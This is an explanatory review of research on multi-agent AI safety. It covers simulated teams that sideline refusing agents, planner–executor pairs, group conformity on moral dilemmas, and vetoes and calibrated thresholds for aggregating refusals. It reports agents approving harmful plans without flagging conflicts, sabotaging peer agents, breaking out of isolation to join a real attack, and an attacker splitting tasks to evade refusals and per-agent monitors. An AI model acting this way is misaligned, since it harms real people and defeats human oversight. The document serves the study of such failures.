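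Other agents sometimes ignored emails from agents that objected, then stopped writing to them. As a result, the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those that had gone along with the request. In one team working on the bank's loans, some agents raised ethical concerns while the rest carried on, and the proposal scored 6.2 out of 7 on business and 1.6 on ethics. That team's prompts had told the agents to ignore ethics, but Shen and colleagues also describe refusing agents being excluded in teams with ordinary prompts.

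Excluding agents that refuse is in effect an aggregation rule, although nobody chose it. A specialist's refusal neither blocks the proposal nor counts as a vote against it, so the team refuses only if the final writer does or if almost everyone else has dropped out. This is close to the rule that one compliant copy is enough, which had the highest harmful compliance in the voting example. Giving every agent a veto would solve that problem, but one overcautious web searcher could then end a harmless project.

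Review did not catch these failures reliably. In another run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. A critique loop has the same weakness if its critic checks only for other kinds of fault.

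Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each leaves the ethical check to someone else. They did not test this by removing the reviewers. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the gap, but the main text and appendices report no results from them. The conclusion leaves mitigation to future work.

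When agents in a team noticed a problem, they often added a warning where a single agent would have refused. In the loan task, the single agent declined to target poor and minority borrowers and proposed products that would improve customers' finances. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 on business and 7 out of 7 on ethics. A team with ordinary prompts kept the targeting and added a plan to document the bank's reasons in case regulators objected. Its proposal scored 5.5 on business and 2.5 on ethics. The paper attributes the team's behaviour to helpfulness, because a model trained to accommodate its users may also accommodate other agents.

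The paper supports these four explanations with examples. It does not count how often each pattern occurred or remove the patterns one at a time, so a developer can't tell from it which to fix first.

Separating roles can also be a safety measure. *Artificial organisations* (2026) argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people by limiting what each person can see and do and by having others challenge the work. It applies this idea to a document-writing system in which one agent drafts the text and another checks whether the facts support it. Unlike the reviewers in the software team, the checker has a definite question to answer, but it looks for unsupported claims rather than harm.

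### Newer models and other developers

The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. A workshop version of the study was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the latest version changes "are" to "can be". Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's.

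| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. Single agents scored about the same with either model on these tasks, so the change came from the teams. The teams also lost their business advantage, which means that they mostly did what a single agent would have done. Some Opus 4.5 teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about a car plant and one about an election.

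In the news task, single agents and teams both scored 0.213 higher on ethics with the newer model, so the gap between them stayed the same. Better training can therefore make both safer without making a team as safe as its members. The paper does not explain why the news task differed.

With GPT-4.1, teams and single agents had similarly low ethics scores, so the lack of a gap does not show that either was safe. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often did better on business because agents in teams failed to send emails or formatted them wrongly. Neither model was trained on Claude's constitution, so the researchers also graded the proposals against OpenAI's published rules. Teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios.

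The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are less clear. The main text describes a gap as large as Opus 4.1's. But the appendix reports that teams and single agents had similar business scores under ordinary prompts, and that teams had notably lower ethics scores when the prompts told agents to ignore ethics.

Those hostile prompts affected the tasks differently. In the consultancy task, they made single Opus 4.1 agents refuse more often, which widened the gap between single agents and teams. In the sepsis task, single agents still would not discharge patients whose lives were in danger, while teams were more willing to put cost first. In the news task, single agents followed the prompts as readily as teams did, so the gap closed.

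How the agents were organised mattered less than which model they used. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with flat, hierarchical, central-hub and random structures. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the ethics and business scores. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. Even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in the business score. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.75–0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

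### A planner and an executor

The smallest team with specialised roles has two agents, one that plans and one that carries out the plan. Liu and colleagues measured harmful compliance directly in such pairs on 30 harmful scenarios, with three runs of each. They tested a plain version of each request and a version reworded to resemble routine work. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the planning, except when it was the executor and GPT-4o-mini planned instead. When they tested the full pair, they also presented the task to the executor as already approved.

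| Request and set-up | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, executor alone | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Plain, full pair | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reworded, executor alone | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Reworded, planner's output sent as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Reworded, full pair | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

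The plain requests give the most direct comparison, because the user asks for the same thing in both set-ups. Adding a planner lowered compliance by 12 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Claude, but raised it by 29 for Gemini and 8 for DeepSeek. A developer who chose an executor by testing each model alone would have picked Gemini, which was the safest alone but the second least safe when paired with a planner.

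The planner protects the system mainly when it refuses. In a subset of 30 runs with plain requests and GPT-4o-mini as executor, compliance was 6.3% after the planner refused and 78.6% after it wrote steps. These percentages match 1 of 16 runs and 11 of 14. Liu and colleagues compare the 78.6% with 64.4% for reworded requests without a planner and conclude that a plan can make a request more dangerous. The comparison is weak because the 78.6% comes from only 14 runs, it compares plain requests with reworded ones, and it excludes requests the planner refused.

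Refusal also explains less of the planner's benefit on reworded requests than the paper suggests. The Claude planner refused 46.7% of plain requests but only 8.9% of reworded ones. Its output lowered GPT-4o-mini's compliance on reworded requests by 23 points, and refusals can account for at most about 9 of those. The rest must come from the plans themselves, perhaps because they contained caveats or left out the harmful part. A weaker planner protects less in both ways. GPT-4o-mini refused 13.5% of plain requests and 1.1% of reworded ones.

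Liu and colleagues also ran each model as both planner and executor, so the pair was two copies of the same model in different roles. This table breaks down the change in compliance, in percentage points, between a plain request to one copy and a reworded request to the pair.

| Model in both roles | Rewording | Planner's output | Approval in the executor's prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +18.3 | −24.4 | +23.3 | +17.2 |
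| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.3 | −11.7 | −5.6 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +13.3 | +34.4 | +17.8 | +65.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +14.4 | +5.6 | +21.1 | +41.1 |

Two copies of Gemini complied with 75.6% of the reworded requests. Most of the increase came from Gemini's own plans, whereas plans by GPT-4o-mini and Claude lowered compliance when given to copies of the same model. For GPT-4o-mini, the effects of the planner and the approval almost cancel out, so the rewording could account for the whole rise. The total changes for GPT-4o-mini and Claude could also be due to chance.

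The effect of the full pair was much smaller on 84 scenarios adapted from four published tests of agent safety. With the original planners, the total change between sending one model a plain request and sending the pair a reworded one was +10 points for Gemini, +2 for GPT-4o-mini, −4 for Claude and −6 for DeepSeek. The effect of rewording shrank less, and across all 114 scenarios it was about 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek and close to zero for Claude. The researchers wrote the reworded requests, so these results do not show how often a planner would inadvertently disguise a harmful request.

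Errors by the judge could change several of these results. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the main judge. For every executor, it counted more compliance than the two other judge models. On a smaller sample with one run per scenario, rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance by 26.7 points according to the main judge, but lowered it by 3.3 according to Claude. A person checked 20 outputs from the published tests and disagreed with the main judge on five, all of which the judge had wrongly counted as compliance. The rates in the first table are therefore probably too high.

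The executors also only wrote text, without using tools, and all four were small or fairly old models. One sentence in the executor's instructions was changed to tell it to evaluate the task independently instead of presenting the task as approved. This change, which worked so well on GPT-4o-mini, also cut DeepSeek's compliance from 60.0% to 23.3%. The paper gives no results for harmless tasks under that instruction, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

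### Larger teams of current models

Tests of 2026 models in teams have mostly measured coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that tried to build a computer game. Some prompts only told the agents to form teams, others prescribed the kinds of team, and others made one agent chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. Assigning different roles may therefore have less effect than one would expect, at least when every role runs on the same model.

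In another of Anthropic's tests, which is closer to the problem of the ignored specialist, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, and each fact that would have corrected the mistake was known to only one agent. After a discussion, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, but only 17–36% of the time in groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The decisions were harmless, but a specialist who alone knows why a plan is dangerous is in the same position as an agent with an unshared fact. Anthropic found that performance rose with the model's intelligence, which suggests that groups of stronger models may overlook fewer such warnings.

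Agents can also do harm that nobody requested when their assignments conflict. In another test, three copies each had to convert the same program into a different language, without knowing about the others. All the models tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents' work. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of their 120 runs with a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

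*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's largest published team, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed all the team's actions. These controls work even if no agent objects. Because the task was harmless, the run does not show how often such a team would carry out a harmful one. A classifier that checks one command at a time also has as little information about the overall plan as a helper does.

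### Incidents outside controlled comparisons

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Unlike the simulated consultancies, these attackers divided the work to get past refusals. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats the case as evidence that a group of agents can be less safe than its members. Anderson also cites research showing that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against this kind of splitting, so a monitor would need to see the whole team's work.

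Other incidents involved actions that no user had asked for, so they are not strictly harmful compliance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them later joined the attack. In at least one case, an agent cited its peers' participation in its written reasoning as grounds for continuing, which resembles the conformity seen in experiments.

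The incident does not show how much being in a group changed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the test and used models with reduced refusals on such tasks. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have reached mostly agents that were already willing to misbehave. The messages also made the agents more capable by giving some of them methods they would not have found alone.

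Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Some instances used accounts that other agents had created, but the count does not show how much this contact changed the model's behaviour.

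According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, helped make them defer to other agents. If that is right, training models to work better in teams could also make them more likely to accept a harmful plan from another agent. The Opus 4.5 results show that newer models do not necessarily become worse in this way, but the study did not identify which part of their training made the difference.

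## Group discussion and the endorsement of harm

The simulated companies combined discussion with a business goal and a division of labour, so they can't show what discussion does on its own. Copies with equal roles and no attacker among them might still persuade one another to accept harm. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, groups accepted harm more readily than single copies. Nobody knows whether such groups also carry out more harmful requests, because researchers have measured ratings and opinions instead.

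### Six models, alone and in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji et al., 2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a greater benefit to others. Judging the harm acceptable because it leads to the best total outcome is called *utilitarian*. Working alone, a copy of a model wrote one argument and rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a consensus, and then each copy gave a private rating.

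Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 across all the dilemmas and by 1.8 in personal dilemmas, where someone harms the victim directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. If a lone copy rated such an act 5 or higher 20% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.8 would raise that to 31%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where someone causes the harm indirectly, for example by pulling a switch. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other.

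On personal dilemmas, a lone copy's average rating ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral point of 4. Some of the shift may therefore reflect groups finding the act less unacceptable rather than endorsing it. The shift also differs from group polarisation, in which discussion among people tends to push opinions further in the direction the group already favours. Polarisation would have lowered these ratings. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for polarisation among language-model agents and found an average shift of only −0.09 scale points across 24 set-ups.

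In one discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues published, a parent in wartime must hand over one of two children to be killed, or lose both. The first copy started with a rating of 2. The two copies then praised each other's reasoning and raised their ratings until both reached 6, and one went up to 7 in private. Neither ever lowered its rating. But both children would die if the parent refused, so the higher rating is not obviously the worse judgement.

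The table shows how much discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating for each model. A value of 1 means no change, and "n.s." marks results that could be due to chance. The last two columns come from a set of separate dilemmas that compare harm through action with harm through inaction.

| Model | Main dilemmas | Harm through action | Harm through inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 1.6 (n.s.) | 0.35 |
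| Qwen3 32B | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 (borderline) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 1.1 (n.s.) | 1.1 (n.s.) |
| QwQ | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.4 (n.s.) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 (n.s.) | 0.15 |

All six models became more accepting of harm on the main dilemmas, though for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three. Results on the other set of dilemmas were mixed. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma became much less accepting of harm through inaction, and groups of Qwen2.5 became less accepting of harm through action. The figures for Qwen3 and QwQ on harm through action are identical, including the standard error, so one model's figures may be a copying mistake.

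### Explanations for the shift

Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to find out why the ratings rose. One measures impartiality, or equal concern for everyone, separately from willingness to harm a person as a means to an end. They write that groups became more impartial overall, but in their results for individual models, impartiality fell in five of the six, significantly in three. Willingness to harm rose significantly in five models. If the individual results are right, most of these groups became more willing to accept harm without becoming more impartial.

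Human groups also make more utilitarian judgements than individuals, and one recent study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The researchers used a second questionnaire to test that explanation in the models. With all six models pooled, ratings rose significantly only where the beneficial act broke no moral rule (p = 0.045). For GPT-4.1, ratings rose significantly only where the best outcome required breaking a rule (p = 0.049). Both results are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the researchers ran many tests, so neither is strong evidence for a particular cause.

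The language of the arguments changed too. One classifier labeled disgust as the main emotion in 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments. Another detected approval in 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments, but some of that approval was probably for the other agents' reasoning, as in the wartime discussion.

### Peers or extra turns

Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups that talked for six rounds with lone copies that answered once. No copy reflected alone for as long as the groups talked, so the shift may come partly from writing about the dilemma at length. The statistical analysis also did not account for agents in the same discussion influencing each other's ratings, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

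Two studies of policy opinions show how much this control can matter. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents either debated in groups of six or continued alone in a monologue. Across six models, they changed sides in 41–50% of cases in debate and 39–44% in monologue. A researcher who ran only the debates might have attributed nearly all of those changes to the group.

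In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten copies of a model discussed subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. In the control, the copies answered the same survey 20 times without discussion. Opinions among copies of Claude Opus 5 converged almost equally in both conditions, with their spread falling from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. Opinions among copies of GPT-4.1 moved apart without discussion, to a spread of 0.60, and closer together with discussion, to 0.34.

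Discussion did have a clear effect when the prompts gave agents firm opposing views. Every agent from the five models tested stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents left theirs when discussion was allowed. The control without discussion removed both the peers' messages and the task of writing statements, so it does not isolate the effect of reading other agents' messages.

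Whether models answer simultaneously or in turn can also change the result. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of different models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6–3.1% of disputes, compared with 28–41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 followed earlier speakers much more. The copies in the wartime discussion also spoke in turn, so part of their shift may depend on that format.

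### A dilemma rating and a harmful request

A utilitarian answer to a dilemma is not harmful compliance. Developers generally allow models to discuss dilemmas, so a model breaks no rule whichever rating on the scale it gives. It judges an act in a story and produces nothing that anyone could use to cause harm. The dilemmas also offer a benefit that might outweigh the harm. A request for a phishing email offers no such benefit, so a strict utilitarian would refuse to write it.

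The shift could matter more for requests that come with a moral justification, such as a request to break into a company's computers to expose a crime. A group might accept a justification that a single copy would reject, but none of these experiments included such requests.

Prompt wording can also change whether a model gives an opinion at all. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on trolley-style dilemmas, with four versions of each prompt. The reasoning models gave utilitarian answers 43% and 71% of the time in some versions, but in others they mostly declined to answer or chose a non-utilitarian option. A dilemma score is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will refuse.

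Results from moral dilemmas may exaggerate the effect of discussion on refusals. In the debate experiment by Batra and colleagues, unanimity rose most on moral dilemmas and little on plainly harmful requests.

### Group size

Keshmirian and colleagues tested only groups of two and three. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of two to many thousands of agents, using a much simpler task called the naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen copies of a model each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each copy remembers only its last five encounters, and the game normally ends when the whole group uses the same word.

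Running thousands of copies would be expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history. They then simulated the groups from those probabilities. With four models and eleven pairs of words, they found that a group can do three things to its members' initial preferences:

- It can amplify one. Llama copies that slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often as a group.
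- It can create one. GPT-4o copies had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups mostly settled on "African".
- It can reverse one. Llama copies initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, where the result depends on how the model typically reacts to its recent encounters. That reaction can differ from the choice it makes with an empty memory, so a group can settle on the word its members were less likely to choose at first.

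The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests one group size could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another. For example, a test with five Llama copies would not have shown the reversal that appears with six.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on. They state that this gap does not directly correspond to a departure from human values, and they do not judge which words are better. The game also rewards agents for matching, whereas a copy that refuses a harmful request normally gains nothing by agreeing with the others. An instruction to reach a consensus might create a similar pressure to agree.

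### When a majority sustains itself

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 copies of a model. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from gun control to pizza versus pasta. At each step, one copy read a list of all the others' opinions, without any arguments, and chose which of the two opinions to support. It had no memory of earlier steps and did not know its own previous opinion.

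Two quantities predicted the choices well. The first, β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority, and the second, h, measures its own bias. If m is the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When β is above 1 and h is small enough, a majority can sustain itself even against the model's bias, because each agent that reconsiders sees mostly the opposing view. The largest bias that still allows this is

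h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The study did not test refusals, but an invented example shows how the model would apply to them. Let A mean refusing, with β = 2 and h = 0.2. A copy in an evenly divided group then refuses 69% of the time, so the group would normally end up refusing. But if fewer than about 28% of the copies refuse at the start, a large group moves toward complying and settles with about 94% of copies doing so. A modest increase in bias to h = 0.3 would prevent this, because it exceeds the limit h_c, which is 0.27 for β = 2. A copy in an evenly divided group would then refuse 77% of the time, and the group would return to refusing from any starting point.

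De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a majority against the model's bias could persist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When they started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly identified, for most pairs, whether the group stayed there or recovered. Gemma groups could get stuck on the disfavoured side of a question about gender, but always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, larger groups tended to have weaker biases and an equal or stronger tendency to follow the majority, so they may get stuck more easily.

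The paper concludes that aligning each agent does not guarantee a safe group, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that a group can hold an opinion contrary to the one it would reach from an even split. Many of the pairs of options concern taste or ordinary political disagreement. If an agent's reply did not name one of the two options, the researchers discarded it and left the agent's opinion unchanged. An agent that declined to choose therefore had no effect on the group, whereas under a veto its refusal would decide the outcome.

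### How many peers agree

In a small group, a copy usually reads arguments and knows what it said before. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this situation in *Beyond Sycophancy*, using 78 moral dilemmas and seven models. One copy chose a position on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three other copies of the same model, and answered again. The researchers assigned the peers' positions so that three, two, one or none supported the first copy's side. The table gives the change in the probability of the first copy's initial answer, in percentage points, for four of the models.

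| Model | All three support | One supports, two oppose | All three oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +13 | +27 | −15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +17 | +31 | −13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +32 | +39 | +25 |
| Phi-4 | +25 | −9 | −36 |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, the two weaker models, moved a little further from their first answer with each additional opposing peer. The five stronger models kept their first answer until all three peers opposed it, and two kept it even then. When all three peers opposed the first answer, its final probability was below one half in 41.5% of trials with the stronger models and 91.5% with the weaker ones.

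When one peer supports the copy and two oppose it, the group is evenly split, counting the copy itself, although Wang and Koch describe this as a majority against the copy. The result therefore shows that stronger models keep their position in an even split. It does not show that one supporter is enough for them to keep it against a larger majority. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence in its first answer rose in all three conditions, which suggests that answering again may raise confidence regardless of the peers' responses.

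Wang and Koch's stronger models resisted their peers more, while De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to follow majorities more. The studies' designs probably explain much of the difference. Wang and Koch's copies had already taken a position they could defend, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw only a list of labels, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. Wang and Koch's stronger models were also mostly newer, so their study can't separate the effect of capability from that of changes in training.

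### Testing refusals directly

Like the conformity experiments, these results suggest that discussion would change refusals least on plainly harmful requests. Wang and Koch found that models defended positions far from neutral more firmly. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a strong bias prevents a contrary majority from persisting. But this prediction assumes that a trained refusal behaves like an opinion, which may be wrong.

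A direct test would give copies of one current model the same harmful requests under three conditions: a single answer, private reflection, and discussion among equals with no attacker. Private reflection would have to use at least as much computation as the discussion. After the last round, each copy would write its response to the request in private instead of rating an act or choosing an option. The requests could come from Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that models should refuse, which Vijjini and colleagues used in their study of rank. A judge model could score the responses, and people could check the unclear cases.

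The groups should range from two copies to several dozen, since a result for three may not hold for six. Each request should appear once on its own and once with a claimed benefit to others. If discussion raised harmful compliance only for requests with a claimed benefit, the utilitarian shift would be a likely cause. Including harmless requests that look alarming would show whether discussion also changed over-refusal. If the researchers recorded each copy's response before the discussion, they could use the same runs to calculate how a majority rule and a veto would perform with and without discussion.

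## Aggregation rules that carry a safety guarantee

The compliance rates in the earlier sections hold for the models and prompts that researchers tested. For a few aggregation rules, researchers have instead proved a limit on how often the system can fail. Such a proof has to specify which failure it limits, what it assumes about the members, and how often the system will *abstain*, which means returning no answer because its rule found too little agreement. The abstention rate matters because a system that always abstains meets any limit on harmful compliance.

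### A majority that an attacker can't move

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a guarantee for an odd number of models that each give a verdict, such as "refuse" or "comply". If more than half of the models give the same verdict on a request and on every slightly altered version of it, the majority vote of the whole group gives that verdict on all those versions. The proof only involves counting. With five models, if three refuse every version, the majority vote is to refuse, however the other two vote.

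The steady models must also agree. Suppose three of the five never change their verdict, but two of those three refuse and one complies. An attacker who sways the other two then has a majority for complying.

The theorem doesn't assume that the models err independently, but it covers one request at a time, and a developer rarely knows which requests meet its condition. Suppose each of five models consistently refuses 90% of harmful requests. If their failures were independent, three or more would fail together on only 0.9% of requests. Without independence, up to 16.7% of requests could be unprotected, because failures average 0.5 per request and it takes three to lose the majority (0.5 / 3). Correlated errors move the share for a real group towards this higher figure.

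The guarantee also concerns stability rather than safety, since three models that always comply would form a stable majority too. It assumes fixed verdicts, but Larsen found that some refusals vary from run to run even at temperature zero. It covers only small changes to the text, and Maloyan treats jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) as too large a change for such bounds.

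Committees can still help against attacks too large for a safety guarantee to cover. In one of Maloyan's experiments, an automated attack planted instructions in text that a model was grading. The attack succeeded in 73.8% of cases against Gemma 3 4B alone and in 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. Gemma was the most vulnerable open model tested, so the improvement over a typical committee member would be smaller.

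A developer can also build a group so that an attacker can reach only a few members. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses models trained on separate parts of a dataset. Someone who alters k training examples can then affect at most k models, and each changed vote cuts the winner's lead by at most two. A lead of 2k + 1 votes is therefore safe. If nine of eleven models vote one way, their lead is seven, and three altered examples can't overturn it. Copies of one model don't have this protection, because a bad training example affects every copy.

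### Setting a veto threshold from data

The best number of refusals to require for a veto depends on the group, as the voting examples showed. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing that number with a safety guarantee. The paper's examples include finding tumours in images and answering questions, but a veto also meets the method's conditions.

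The developer collects n harmful prompts, runs the whole group on each one and records how many copies refuse. For each possible threshold, the developer then counts k, the number of prompts on which the system would comply. The method selects the most permissive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target rate of harmful compliance. With 199 prompts and a 5% target, (k + 1) / 200 must be at most 0.05, so at most 9 prompts may lead to compliance.

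In the invented five-copy example from the section on voting, we would expect about 7 of 199 prompts to lead to compliance under a one-refusal veto, 21 if blocking takes two refusals, and 33 under a majority rule. Only the one-refusal veto passes, with an over-refusal rate of between 5% and 22.6%. If it led to compliance on ten or more prompts, no rule would pass and the developer would have to refuse every request. With a true harmful compliance rate of 3.4%, the veto would fail by chance in about one calibration in seven.

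The proof assumes that the calibration prompts and the next harmful prompt are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. If a threshold leads to compliance on at most 10 of the 200, the chance that the new prompt is one of them is at most 5%. The developer can't yet see the response to the new prompt, so they count it as a failure in advance and allow at most 9 failures among the 199 calibration prompts. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases compliance, so the 5% bound still holds.

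The guarantee doesn't require the copies' votes to be independent. If the copies share a blind spot, it shows up in the calibration counts, as long as some of the calibration prompts trigger it. This is a large advantage over calculations based on the jury theorem.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new prompts, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. The rate after a single calibration can be higher. When Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of tumour pixels that a model missed, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%.

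The guarantee also averages over kinds of request, so a system could meet a 5% target while complying with most requests in one rare category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents' tool calls by giving each type of field its own threshold and target. Separate thresholds need more data, because even with no failures, each one needs at least 19 prompts for a 5% target, 99 for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. The prompts also need accurate labels, because the guarantee doesn't cover harmful compliance that the judge misses.

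### When users adapt or copies start to talk

A user who reads a refusal and rewords the request is no longer sending prompts like those in the calibration set. In the five-copy example, a user who finds the gap in the model's training and sends only gap prompts gets past the one-refusal veto 16.8% of the time. In ten attempts, that user has an 84% chance of getting past it at least once.

Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the damage using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. Their bound is α plus the sum of the distances between the new prompt and each calibration prompt. With 199 calibration prompts, a distance of 0.005 each takes the bound above 100%. If all the prompts are independent draws, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound, in which the rate can rise by at most the distance between the old source and the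 new one. A distance of 0.1 would then turn a 5% limit into a 15% limit. But a determined attacker can push the distance close to 1, which makes both bounds useless.

If the developer knows how the mix of requests has changed, they can reweight the calibration prompts to match. If they can list the likely rewordings in advance, they can also count a prompt as a failure when any of its rewordings leads to compliance. The guarantee then covers only those rewordings.

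The bound also fails if the copies voted separately during calibration but later read one another's answers, because the calibration counts came from a different system. In the three-copy example of conformity, sharing answers raised harmful compliance under a veto eightfold. Repeating the calibration while the copies share answers restores the guarantee, provided that they keep no memory between requests, because with such memory later requests are no longer exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

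The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increase compliance. This always holds when the system counts votes it has already recorded, but it can fail if the threshold affects the discussion, for example by deciding when the discussion stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the failure rate can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee needs only a weaker property, stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example has little effect on the result.

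### Consensus sampling

A calibrated veto works only if someone can recognise harmful compliance. Nobody can reliably do so for some outputs, such as an image that hides a secret message or a long program with a planted flaw. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule for such cases that compares the probabilities different models give an output instead of inspecting the output itself. If several models would have produced an output with similar probability, no single bad model can be responsible for it.

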